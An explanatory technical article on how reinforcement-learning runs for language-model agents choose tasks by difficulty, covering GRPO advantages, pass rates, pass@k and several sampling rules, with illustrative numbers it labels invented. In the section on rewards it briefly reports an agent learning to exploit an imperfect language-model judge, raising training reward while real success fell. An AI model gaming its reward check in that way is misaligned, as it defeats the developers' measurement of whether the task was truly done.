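# Difficulty-biased task sampling in reinforcement learning for language-model agents, and the role of easy tasks

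## How a training run chooses its tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. A check scores each attempt, and an update makes behaviour that scored well more likely. A language-model agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by clicking in a browser or running commands, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. Developers usually have a pool of hundreds or thousands of training tasks and must decide how often to use each one. Uniform sampling gives every task the same chance of being drawn, while difficulty-biased sampling draws hard tasks more often than their share of the pool.

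The choice of tasks matters because attempts take a lot of compute. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a training environment of nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites, where collecting 1,800 attempts took half an hour on 128 CPUs and 24 high-end GPUs. The main training run in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used about 54,000 attempts on a pool of some 2,200 tasks, or roughly 25 per task. Attempts at tasks that the model always or never solves leave fewer attempts for other tasks, and *BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes uniform sampling for this reason.

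### One task through one training step

One WebGym task sends the agent to the Polish website of the pet-food maker Royal Canin to find the recommended daily amount of food for an adult British Shorthair cat with a target weight of 5 kg and a moderate activity level. The training method in this example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO has the model try the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. Yang and colleagues apply it to tasks from the WebGym pool, and the steps below roughly follow their method. The group size of eight attempts and the results are invented for illustration.

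The sampler draws the cat-food task, and eight separate browsers open at the same starting page. In each browser, the current model repeatedly looks at a screenshot, writes some reasoning, and clicks or types. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. The model picks its words partly at random, so the eight rollouts diverge. In one, the model finds the feeding table and reads the right line. In another, it gives the figure for a heavier cat, and in a third, it uses up its allowed steps on a cookie banner.

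An automatic check then gives each rollout a verifiable reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on self-hosted websites, where a fixed rule can check for a target page or a confirmation message. Live websites seldom allow this, so Bai and colleagues have a second language model compare the rollout with a checklist of facts and give a reward of 1 only if every item is satisfied. The cat-food checklist has five items: the breed, the age, the weight, the activity level and the amount of food. Such a judge can be wrong, and the agent will learn to exploit its errors. When Yang and colleagues used an untuned 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, training rewards rose, but success on the evaluation tasks was much lower.

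Suppose that two of the eight rollouts succeed. GRPO converts each reward *r* into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) in the two successful rollouts and lowers it in the six failed ones. Every turn of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a good first click loses probability if the rollout went wrong ten steps later. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can change the model. In the settings of Yang and colleagues, the update stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% above its value when the rollouts ran, and stops lowering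 it once it is 20% below. The trainer combines these terms with those from the other tasks in the batch and changes the model's weights, and the next step starts from the slightly changed model.

### Pass rates, empty groups and repeated attempts

A task's pass rate, *p*, is the share of the current model's rollouts on it that succeed. Two successes in eight rollouts give an estimate of 0.25, but that estimate is rough. If a task's true pass rate is 0.1, all eight rollouts will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43).

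If all eight rollouts of a task fail, the group mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and GRPO assigns every rollout an advantage of zero. The same happens if all eight succeed, since the mean is then 1. Such a zero-variance group takes as much compute to collect as any other but provides no reward signal. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this loss to small groups, because many of these tasks have a pass rate between 0 and 1 and more rollouts would have shown it. Yang and colleagues discard zero-variance groups and keep sampling until they have a fixed number of useful ones. They call the result a "natural curriculum", because the remaining tasks are those the model solves some of the time. This method needs no difficulty labels, but the discarded rollouts still use compute.

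A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. For a task with a known pass rate it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a pass rate of 0.25 gives a pass@4 of 68%. In practice the pass rate is itself an estimate, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting an estimate into this formula biases the answer. They instead run *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

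pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of picks that contain only failures. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Averaged over many tasks, pass@k tells a developer how much of the pool lies within the model's reach if it may try repeatedly.

Whether a task counts as unsolved can depend heavily on how many times the model attempts it. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that the same model solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the third problem, all eight attempts in a group would fail 96% of the time, but a hundred attempts would have about a 39% chance of including a solution. Xiong and colleagues found that a small mathematics model solved 26.5% of a set of problems on the first attempt and 81.3% within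 256 attempts.

### What counts as a hard task

Many training runs sort their tasks by difficulty without measuring pass rates. The method that takes the least compute is to give each task a fixed label. Bai and colleagues count the facts on a task's checklist and call one to three easy, four to six medium, and seven or more hard, so the cat-food task, with five, is medium. For Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of terms in the equation.

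A checklist also lets designers make easier tasks from harder ones. One WebGym task asks for an upcoming concert by a prize-winning pianist, with details of the pianist and the event, and its checklist has nine facts in three groups. Dropping one or two groups yields five smaller tasks with three to seven facts each. WebGym's difficulty label tracks the length of the work: rollouts on easy, medium and hard tasks take 7.8, 9.9 and 11.9 steps on average. But the label doesn't measure whether the model can do the task, and even a single fact is out of reach if it is behind a menu that the agent cannot operate. Bai and colleagues make this distinction by using "difficulty" only for their label and "hardness" for whether a task is in fact difficult.

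Another method is to measure each task's pass rate once, before training starts, and sort the pool by it. The pass rate is usually measured on the base model that will be trained, but another model can be used instead. Setlur and colleagues split a set of mathematics problems into three equal parts by the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the problems in their easy third are those that were easy for a model almost twenty times larger than the one in training.

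The third option is the current model's pass rate, which changes during training. Shen and colleagues index a task's success probability by training step to show that it applies to the model at that step. Running the whole pool before every step would take far too much compute, so they keep a running tally of each task's successes and failures, gradually giving older results less weight. They fill the gaps with estimates from the tasks the model has just attempted.

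These definitions can give the same task different difficulty ratings, and the differences grow as the model improves. The table shows the cat-food task over an imaginary run, where a pass rate below 0.2 counts as hard and one above 0.8 as easy. These cut-offs are arbitrary, as in most studies.

| Point in the run | Current pass rate | By current pass rate | By base model's pass rate | By number of facts |
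|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | hard | hard | medium |
| Middle | 0.50 | medium | hard | medium |
| End | 0.95 | easy | hard | medium |

By the end, all eight rollouts succeed in 66% of groups, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. A sampler that favours hard tasks by the base model's pass rate would keep drawing this task often, while one that uses the current pass rate would by then draw it less often. So "a bias toward hard tasks" describes at least two different policies. If difficulty comes from a fixed label or a one-off measurement, the bias weakens as the tasks it favours stop being hard for the model.

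### The claim under examination

*WebGym* (Bai et al., January 2026) claims that "biasing the sampled tasks towards hard tasks" improves the trained agent and raises sample efficiency, provided that the run also uses easy tasks, either through co-training or in an earlier stage of a curriculum. Sample efficiency is how much the model improves for a given number of rollouts.

Co-training mixes easy and hard tasks in the same stage of a run, while a curriculum changes the mix as the run proceeds, usually from easy to hard. Suppose a run has a budget of 1,000 draws, 300 for easy tasks and 700 for hard ones. Under co-training, every batch of ten tasks has about three easy and seven hard. Under a curriculum, the first 300 draws could all be easy and the remaining 700 all hard. Both runs use the same tasks in a different order. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard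 Curricula* (2026) formalizes this contrast. In its curriculum, each round draws questions from the next difficulty level, while in its baseline every round draws from an even mixture of all levels.

Based on this claim, Bai and colleagues began with easy, medium and hard tasks in the ratio 2:5:3. They describe this as a slight bias, but it is slight only compared with an even split. Their pool is mostly easy tasks, so uniform sampling gives a ratio of about 25:5:1. Their mix therefore raises the share of hard tasks from some 3% to 30%, a ninefold increase, and lowers the share of easy tasks from about 80% to 20%. The later section on agents covers how this mix performed against others.

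They credit the claim to earlier research on language-model reasoning, not to work on web agents, and cite two works in particular. Setlur and colleagues trained on easy mathematics problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, then on medium and hard problems with a limit of about 16,000, so their curriculum raises difficulty and answer length together. Xiong and colleagues don't change which problems are chosen, but give the hard ones more rollouts. In one version the number of rollouts is proportional to 1/√*p*, within set limits, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.04 gets about three times as many as one with a pass rate of 0.36. They point out that drawing a problem more often and giving it a larger group can both implement the same preference for low pass rates. With small groups the two methods differ in practice, because a larger group is more likely to contain the one success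 that GRPO needs.

Bai and colleagues also used a different update rule. Instead of GRPO, they trained only on successful rollouts and did not subtract a group average. Under their rule, a task that all eight rollouts solve still changes the model, whereas under GRPO it provides no training signal. A task that all eight fail provides no signal under either rule. An argument for hard tasks that relies on all-success groups providing no signal therefore applies to GRPO but does not carry over directly to WebGym.

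The claim also combines propositions that could be true or false separately. The most basic is that a model learns more per rollout from hard tasks than from easy ones. This can be tested by comparing runs that spend the same number of rollouts on different mixes, using tasks from outside the training pool for evaluation. The condition about easy tasks also implies that hard tasks alone are not enough, which can be tested with a run that has no easy tasks at all. The result of that run will depend on how "hard" is defined, because a model can learn from a task it solves once in ten attempts but may not learn from one it never solves.

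The wording allows easy tasks to be included either through co-training or in an earlier stage, with no preference given. It also leaves open how many easy tasks a run needs, and whether they must resemble the hard ones, as the cut-down versions of the concert task do, or can come from anywhere in the pool.

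## What a bias toward hard tasks does to the learning signal

GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group, and how often a group has both depends on the task's current pass rate. In this section, a hard task is therefore one where the model's pass rate is low at that training step.

### How often a group is mixed

If a task has pass rate *p* and its rollouts are independent, all *N* of them succeed with probability *p*ᴺ and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In the remaining cases the group is mixed:

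P(mixed) = 1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The last column of the table gives the average number of rollouts it takes to see both a success and a failure. The formula, 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, comes from *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

| Pass rate | Mixed, *N* = 8 | Mixed, *N* = 64 | Mixed, *N* = 256 | Average rollouts to see both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 10 |
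| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with a pass rate of 0.9 gives a mixed group as often as one with a pass rate of 0.1. Whether favoring hard tasks reduces the number of empty groups therefore depends on the mix of difficulties in the pool, which shifts as the model improves. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight rollouts per problem, the share of groups that failed entirely peaked near 95% early in the run. After about 600 steps, the share that succeeded entirely climbed to 40%, while the share that failed entirely stayed around 20%. A bias toward hard problems would have wasted rollouts early in that run but saved them near the end.

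Larger groups are the obvious remedy for tasks that almost always fail, but they are expensive. At a pass rate of 0.01, a 90% chance of a mixed group takes 229 rollouts. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, describe the loss with an effective rollout count, the average number of rollouts that fall in a mixed group:

*N̂*(*p*) = *N* [1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]

For a task with *p* = 0.01, this comes to 0.6 of 8 rollouts, 30 of 64, or 236 of 256. They therefore recommend large groups for hard problems, and suggest that a problem with 0.1% accuracy may need 10,000 rollouts or more for a stable gradient. A group of 10,000 would contain about ten successes.

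However, the effective count overstates the benefit of large groups. A thousand rollouts at *p* = 0.01 produce ten successes on average, regardless of group size. Even in groups of eight, practically every success is in a mixed group, because the other seven rollouts almost never all succeed too. The rollouts that small groups waste are therefore nearly all failures. Groups of eight also yield more mixed groups per thousand rollouts than groups of 256 do (9.7 against 3.6). Larger groups give a steadier comparison within a single step, but the same number of rollouts then covers fewer steps or fewer tasks.

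Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured this trade-off in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fixed the total number of rollouts and varied how many went to each problem (the group size). Their "easy" mathematics problems had pass rates of 0.3 to 0.6 for the base model, and their hard ones had at most one success in 16. On both sets the best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off, at a lower value on the hard set. Groups of 512 were best for the easy set at high budgets but gave worse final results on the hard one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with very large groups, most rollouts go to problems that stay unsolved, whereas smaller groups allow more updates on the hard problems that the model already solves occasionally. Larger groups did better on a different measure, the share of hard problems that the model solved at least once in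 four attempts.

Chen, Gao and Wu found some support for varying the group size, or number of rollouts per problem, by difficulty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ten problems, with 40 rollouts for each easier problem and 160 for each harder one, and compared it with a run that used 80 for every problem. At equal compute, varying the group size gave a higher pass@16, mostly because the model learned two hard problems that it never learned in the uniform run. However, they also trained on the easier and harder problems in separate runs when they varied the group size, so group size may not explain all of the improvement.

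### Why medium tasks still move the model most

A mixed group provides some signal, but the formula above doesn't give its size. A very simple model does. Suppose that a single adjustable number θ governs the model's success on a task, through the logistic curve *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of this curve is

d*p*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*)

A plain policy-gradient update, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, moves θ in proportion to this slope on average. The slope includes the factor *p* because the model must succeed before it can learn from a success, and the factor 1 − *p* because a success that was already nearly certain changes little. Their product is largest at *p* = 1/2, which is why Shen and colleagues steer their sampler toward that pass rate.

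GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so its expected update is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This curve is flatter than *p*(1 − *p*) but also peaks at *p* = 1/2. *Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result without the logistic model: if a share *p* of the *G* rollouts in a group succeed, the absolute values of GRPO's advantages add up to exactly 2*G*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

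If the sampler draws each task in proportion to 1 − *p*, the task's average contribution under the plain update becomes *p*(1 − *p*)². Its derivative, (1 − *p*)(1 − 3*p*), is zero at *p* = 1/3, so the peak moves from 1/2 to 1/3. Under GRPO the contribution becomes √*p* (1 − *p*)^1.5, which peaks at *p* = 1/4.

| Pass rate | Plain, uniform draws | Plain, draws ∝ 1 − *p* | GRPO, uniform draws | GRPO, draws ∝ 1 − *p* |
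|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | **0.250** | 0.125 | **0.50** | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.222 | **0.148** | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.141 | 0.43 | **0.32** |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The sampler rescales its weights to sum to one, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Before rescaling, the bias cuts the contribution of the task at 0.9 to a tenth and leaves the task at 0.01 almost unchanged. The bias therefore works mainly by reducing the weight of easy tasks, and most of the benefit goes to tasks that the model solves between a tenth and a half of the time. A steeper bias moves the peak further toward hard tasks. With weights of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the plain update peaks at 1/(*k* + 2), so a peak at 0.01 requires *k* = 98, which would almost eliminate medium tasks from the run.

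Li and colleagues arrive at the same expression, *p*(1 − *p*)², in a different way. They use it to approximate how much one update raises a task's pass rate, then multiply it by the chance of a mixed group to decide how many rollouts to give the task.

These results assume that each task has its own parameter, that the sampler knows the current pass rate, and that every rollout takes the same time, although WebGym's hard tasks take longer than its easy ones. The calculation for GRPO also assumes large groups. In a group of eight, the expected update is the expected value of √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of the group's rollouts that succeed. At *p* = 0.01 this is 0.026 instead of 0.10, and with draws proportional to 1 − *p*, the peak is near 0.3 instead of 1/4. The table measures movement in θ. If we measure gain in pass rate instead, the plain update is proportional to *p*²(1 −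 *p*)², and the bias moves its peak only to 2/5.

The argument applies to WebGym's success-only update rule. In the logistic model, each success moves θ by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and successes occur with probability *p*, so the expected update is again proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). An all-success group on an easy task therefore changes the model only slightly. This holds as long as the trainer does not divide each task's update by its number of successes.

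### Sampling weights as a change of objective

A sampler that favours hard tasks also changes what training maximizes. The gradient of a task's pass rate, ∇*p*, is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises that pass rate fastest. When the sampler draws tasks uniformly, a plain update follows the average of ∇*p* over the pool, which raises the average pass rate. If the sampler instead draws each task with weight *w*(*p*), the expected update is proportional to the sum of *w*(*p*)∇*p*. By the chain rule, this sum is the gradient of the sum of *F*(*p*), where *F* is a function whose derivative is *w*. Normalizing the sampling weights to add up to one acts like a change of learning rate.

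For weights of 1 − *p*, integration gives

*F*(*p*) = *p* − *p*²/2 = ½ [1 − (1 − *p*)²]

and the expression in brackets is pass@2. A trainer who draws tasks in proportion to 1 − *p* is therefore maximizing half of the average chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. The general rule is that weights of (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) maximize pass@*k* divided by *k*. This makes sense, because a second attempt only matters when the first one fails.

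The result holds only if the sampler tracks the current pass rate. If the bias comes from a fixed label, as in WebGym, the weights are constant and training maximizes a weighted average of pass rates.

The rule for computing advantages changes the objective in the same way, even when tasks are sampled uniformly. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods with 0/1 rewards maximize an increasing function of the pass rate *p*. For GRPO with large groups, the function is 2 arcsin √*p*, and its derivative, which is the weight a task receives, is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). For methods that average over the correct answers only, the function is close to log *p*, with weight 1/*p*. Log *p* is the objective of maximum likelihood, the standard criterion for fitting a model to examples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*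 (2026) compares the methods by their weight functions, and the table extends that comparison to biased sampling.

| Method | Weight *w*(*p*) | Objective *F*(*p*) | *w* at 0.01 | *w* at 0.5 | *w* at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update, uniform draws | 1 | *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain update, draws ∝ 1 − *p* | 1 − *p* | ½ pass@2 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GRPO, uniform draws | 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 2 arcsin √*p* | 10.1 | 2 | 3.3 |
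| GRPO, draws ∝ 1 − *p* | √((1 − *p*)/*p*) | arcsin √*p* + √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 9.9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/*p* | log *p* | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |

GRPO already favours hard tasks more strongly than a 1 − *p* sampler, but its weight rises again for very easy ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this rise contributes to the fall in pass@k that GRPO often causes on datasets with many easy problems. Drawing tasks in proportion to 1 − *p* removes the rise, so the bias may help under GRPO by correcting how it weights very easy tasks. With small groups, the weight on very hard tasks is much lower than in the table. As *p* approaches zero, it tends to √(*N* − 1), or 2.6 for eight rollouts.

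Dai and colleagues criticize GRPO for giving hard questions small updates, while *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes it as giving them extra weight. Both descriptions fit the logistic model, in which a task's update is its weight times the slope *p*(1 − *p*). GRPO gives hard tasks more weight, but as tasks get harder, the slope falls faster than the weight rises, so a hard task still moves the model less than a medium one.

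Researchers disagree about whether the choice of *F* matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function over the plain pass rate, because a flexible enough model trained to the optimum solves every task with certainty, which is the best outcome under all of these objectives. They compare choosing *F* to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, and add that the practical effect of the choice on a pool of many questions is hard to guess.

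Real runs stop long before that optimum, and the weighting has made a difference in them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation and so approaches the 1/*p* weight as groups grow. After 1,000 steps on about 50,000 math problems, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with MaxRL matched or beat their GRPO counterparts on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, their pass@k was higher than that of both the GRPO model and the untrained base model. In another test, with a 360-million-parameter model on grade-school problems, GRPO and a plain update reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. A developer with a small budget might have stopped before seeing any benefit from weighting hard problems more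 heavily.

### More draws, more rollouts or larger advantages

If the update sums over rollouts, a trainer can double a hard task's expected contribution by drawing it twice as often, running twice as many rollouts per draw, or doubling its advantages. If the update instead averages the rollouts from each draw, running more of them reduces noise but gives the task no extra weight.

The methods differ in compute and noise. Extra draws and extra rollouts both double the compute spent on the task and increase the noise in its contribution by about 40%. Doubling the advantages requires no new rollouts, but it doubles the noise and has no effect on a group whose rollouts all failed. Only new rollouts can produce a success in that case. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) identifies the rarity of correct rollouts as the bottleneck on truly hard questions, and Davis and Recht point out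 that no version of the update can overcome it.

Li and colleagues moved rollouts between tasks. They kept the total at 2,048 per step for 256 problems but gave each problem a different number, up to 93, depending on that problem's pass rate in the previous pass through the data. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 45.2 with ordinary GRPO to 47.5. With half the budget, the gain was larger, from 39.8 to 45.5. The effect on the hardest problems was modest. Of 17,917 training problems, the number that the model still failed on every attempt at the end fell from 3,793 to 3,596.

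GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a single correct rollout among 16 gets an advantage of √15, or 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. Clipping barely reduces this effect because it limits the change in each token's probability, not the advantage. This is a danger because the reward depends only on whether the result is correct, so a lucky guess gets the full advantage, and lucky guesses make up a larger share of the successes on tasks that the model cannot really do.

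Dai and colleagues further enlarge the advantages of hard questions in two steps. They first divide by the mean absolute deviation of the rewards instead of the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same total advantage. For 0/1 rewards, this deviation is twice the variance. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance makes the objective approximately log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of success, so this step raises the weight of easy questions as much as that of hard ones. Only the second step favours hard questions, and the largest weight in a batch is at most 1.65 times the smallest. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the first step raised the average score on six benchmarks from 37.7 to 38.7, and the second raised it to 39.8. With a maximum ratio of 2.7 instead of 1.65, the model scored 39.0.

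Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, start from dynamic sampling, a filter that replaces zero-variance groups with new ones. They prove that this filter multiplies the average advantage of correct and incorrect answers by different factors:

α⁺ = 1 / (1 − *p*^(*G* − 1)) for correct answers

α⁻ = 1 / (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*G* − 1)) for incorrect answers

With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the factor is 1.00 for correct answers and 1.92 for incorrect ones. With groups of 16, the factor for incorrect answers falls to 1.26. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard problems the filter trains the model more to avoid its observed mistakes than to repeat its rare successes.

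The calculation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The average for incorrect answers rises because the filter removes failures whose advantage was zero. The filter doesn't change the advantages inside a mixed group, where the positive and negative values still cancel out. With uniform draws, it doesn't change each task's share of the total update either.

The proposed remedy, DA3PO, may work for a simpler reason, which is that it gives hard tasks more weight. It doubles the advantages of correct answers in groups where fewer than half of the rollouts succeed. In the logistic model, this multiplies the task's expected update by 2 − *p*, which is close to doubling the weight of hard tasks. Compared with DAPO, the GRPO variant it builds on, DA3PO raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6 to 39.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 41.5 to 46.9 for an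 8-billion-parameter one. Average pass@k rose by about six points for both. A factor of 2.5 was worse than 2 for both models and erased most of the smaller model's gain. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they come from each method's best checkpoint and one of the seven benchmarks also served as the validation set.

Both advantage-based methods improved results with moderate factors and did worse with larger ones. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues compared their method with a sampler that draws hard tasks more often, so their experiments don't show which approach makes better use of the same number of rollouts.

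### Tasks that share one model

All of the derivations above assume that an update on one task changes only that task's pass rate. Cheng and colleagues report two findings that contradict this. Under that assumption, extra compute should be better spent on more updates than on larger groups, but in their experiments larger groups performed better at high budgets. Also, some problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time ended the run with a pass rate near zero, whereas in the logistic model the expected update never lowers a pass rate. Cheng and colleagues attribute both findings to interference between problems, and larger groups reduced the number of problems that the model stopped solving.

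In a shared model, a small update on task A changes the pass rate of task B by an amount proportional to *w*(*p*_A) ∇*p*_A · ∇*p*_B. The dot product of the two gradients is positive if the tasks move the model's parameters in similar directions and negative if they move them in opposite ones. An easy task with little left to gain could therefore still raise or lower a hard task's pass rate. Pass rates determine the weight *w*, but we can't infer the sign of the dot product from them, so we need experiments or theories of how tasks are related to tell whether easy tasks help hard ones.

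## Sampling rules and how they compare with uniform sampling

A sampling rule needs an estimate of each task's difficulty and a formula that turns the estimates into draws. The simplest rules fix the ratio between difficulty bands, as WebGym does with its 2:5:3 mix of easy, medium and hard tasks. The sampler picks a band with probability *r*, then picks one of the *n* tasks in that band at random, so each of them has probability

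P(task) = *r* / *n*

Because easy tasks dominate WebGym's pool, this mix samples each hard task nearly 40 times as often as each easy one. A fixed ratio doesn't change as the model improves.

### Weights based on the pass rate

Kimi k1.5 (2025), a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, was trained with an early example of a sampling rule that adapts during training. According to *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the trainer recorded each problem's latest pass rate, *s*, and drew problems in proportion to their failure rate, 1 − *s*. Three problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 would get 6%, 31% and 63% of the draws. The problem the model never solves would come up most often, although it gives GRPO no signal.

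Other rules favour middling pass rates, where GRPO's updates are largest. In *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, Fatemi (2026) gives each problem the priority *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its pass rate, and trains on those with the highest priority. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) samples in proportion to √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.05, and *expo* (2026) uses a bell curve that peaks near 0.5. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower peak, by default weighting each task in proportion to [*p*(1 − *p*)]⁵⁰.

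The table gives each formula's value at five pass rates, relative to its value at 0.5.

| Formula | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − *p* | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2 |
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.36 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0 |
| √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| [*p*(1 − *p*)]⁵⁰ | < 10⁻²² | 1 | 0.0002 | < 10⁻²² | 0 |

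Only the failure-rate rule is biased toward hard tasks in the sense of WebGym's claim. The other rules treat a task with a pass rate of 0.1 like one with a pass rate of 0.9. They still draw hard tasks more often than uniform sampling does if most of the pool is easy.

### Moving the target instead of the estimates

AdaRFT, which Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, keeps each problem's difficulty score fixed and moves a target along the scale. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the percentage of 128 attempts that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model failed. At each step, the sampler takes the problems whose scores are closest to the target *T*, which starts at 0. The trainer then computes the batch's average reward *R* and updates the target:

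*T* ← *T* + 50 · tanh(2(*R* − 0.5)), kept between the lowest and highest allowed scores

If the model solves 80% of the batch, the target rises by 27 points; if it solves 40%, the target falls by 10. The rule therefore steers toward a success rate of one half without re-estimating the pass rate of any problem. It assumes that the problems' order of difficulty is roughly the same for the model in training as for the reference model.

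Kong and colleagues estimate both sides of the comparison. In their method, CDAS, each problem has a difficulty *D* and the model has a competence *C*, and both start at zero. The expected pass rate on a problem is σ(*C* − *D*), where σ is the logistic curve. After each visit, the trainer computes

*d* = σ(*C* − *D*) − *s*

and sets *D* to the average of all *d* values for that problem so far. On a first visit with *C* = 0, the expected pass rate is 0.5, so an actual pass rate of 0.25 gives a difficulty of 0.25. Competence is minus the average difficulty over the pool. The sampler fills half of the batch with problems just above the model's competence and half with problems just below it.

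Once the estimates settle, a problem with *D* = *C* has a pass rate of 0.5 − *C*, which is one half only when *C* is zero. The matched problems therefore get harder as competence rises above zero. In the main run, however, the average reward on the sampled problems settled around 0.55.

### A Bayesian sampler worked by hand

BOTS, the method of Shen and colleagues, represents the uncertainty in each task's pass rate with a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. The distribution's two parameters, α and β, act as counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α / (α + β). BOTS then uses Thompson sampling, which draws one random value from each task's distribution and chooses tasks by those values, so tasks with uncertain estimates are sometimes chosen.

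1. For every task, draw a value from Beta(α, β).
2. Select the tasks whose values are closest to 0.5.
3. Run *n* rollouts on each selected task, count the successes and failures, and update the model.
4. For every other task, predict a pass rate *p̃* from the results in step 3.
5. Multiply every α and β by 0.9 and add a tenth of its starting value. Then add the actual counts for selected tasks. For the others, add 0.1*np̃* to α and 0.1*n*(1 − *p̃*) to β.

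The prediction in step 4 uses pass rates that a weak and a strong reference model achieved before training. If the current model's average on the batch lies a fraction μ of the way from the weak model's average to the strong model's, then

*p̃* = μ · (strong model's pass rate) + (1 − μ) · (weak model's pass rate)

The example below uses four tasks, a batch of two, eight rollouts per task, and starting values of 1 for α and β. It leaves out the full method's smoothing of μ over time. The numbers, including the random draws, are invented to illustrate the middle of a run.

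| Task | Weak / strong model | α, β before | Mean | Random draw | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 / 1.0 | 7, 3 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.4 / 0.8 | 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | **0.08** |
| C | 0.1 / 0.5 | 2, 6 | 0.25 | 0.38 | **0.12** |
| D | 0.0 / 0.4 | 1, 9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The sampler selects B and C. Without the random draws, it would have selected A and B, whose means are closest to 0.5. Suppose the model solves B in six of eight rollouts and C in two. Task B's new α is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 + 6 = 10.6 and its new β is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 + 2 = 6.6, so its mean rises to 0.62. Task C's new α is 3.9 and its new β is 11.5, so its mean stays at 0.25.

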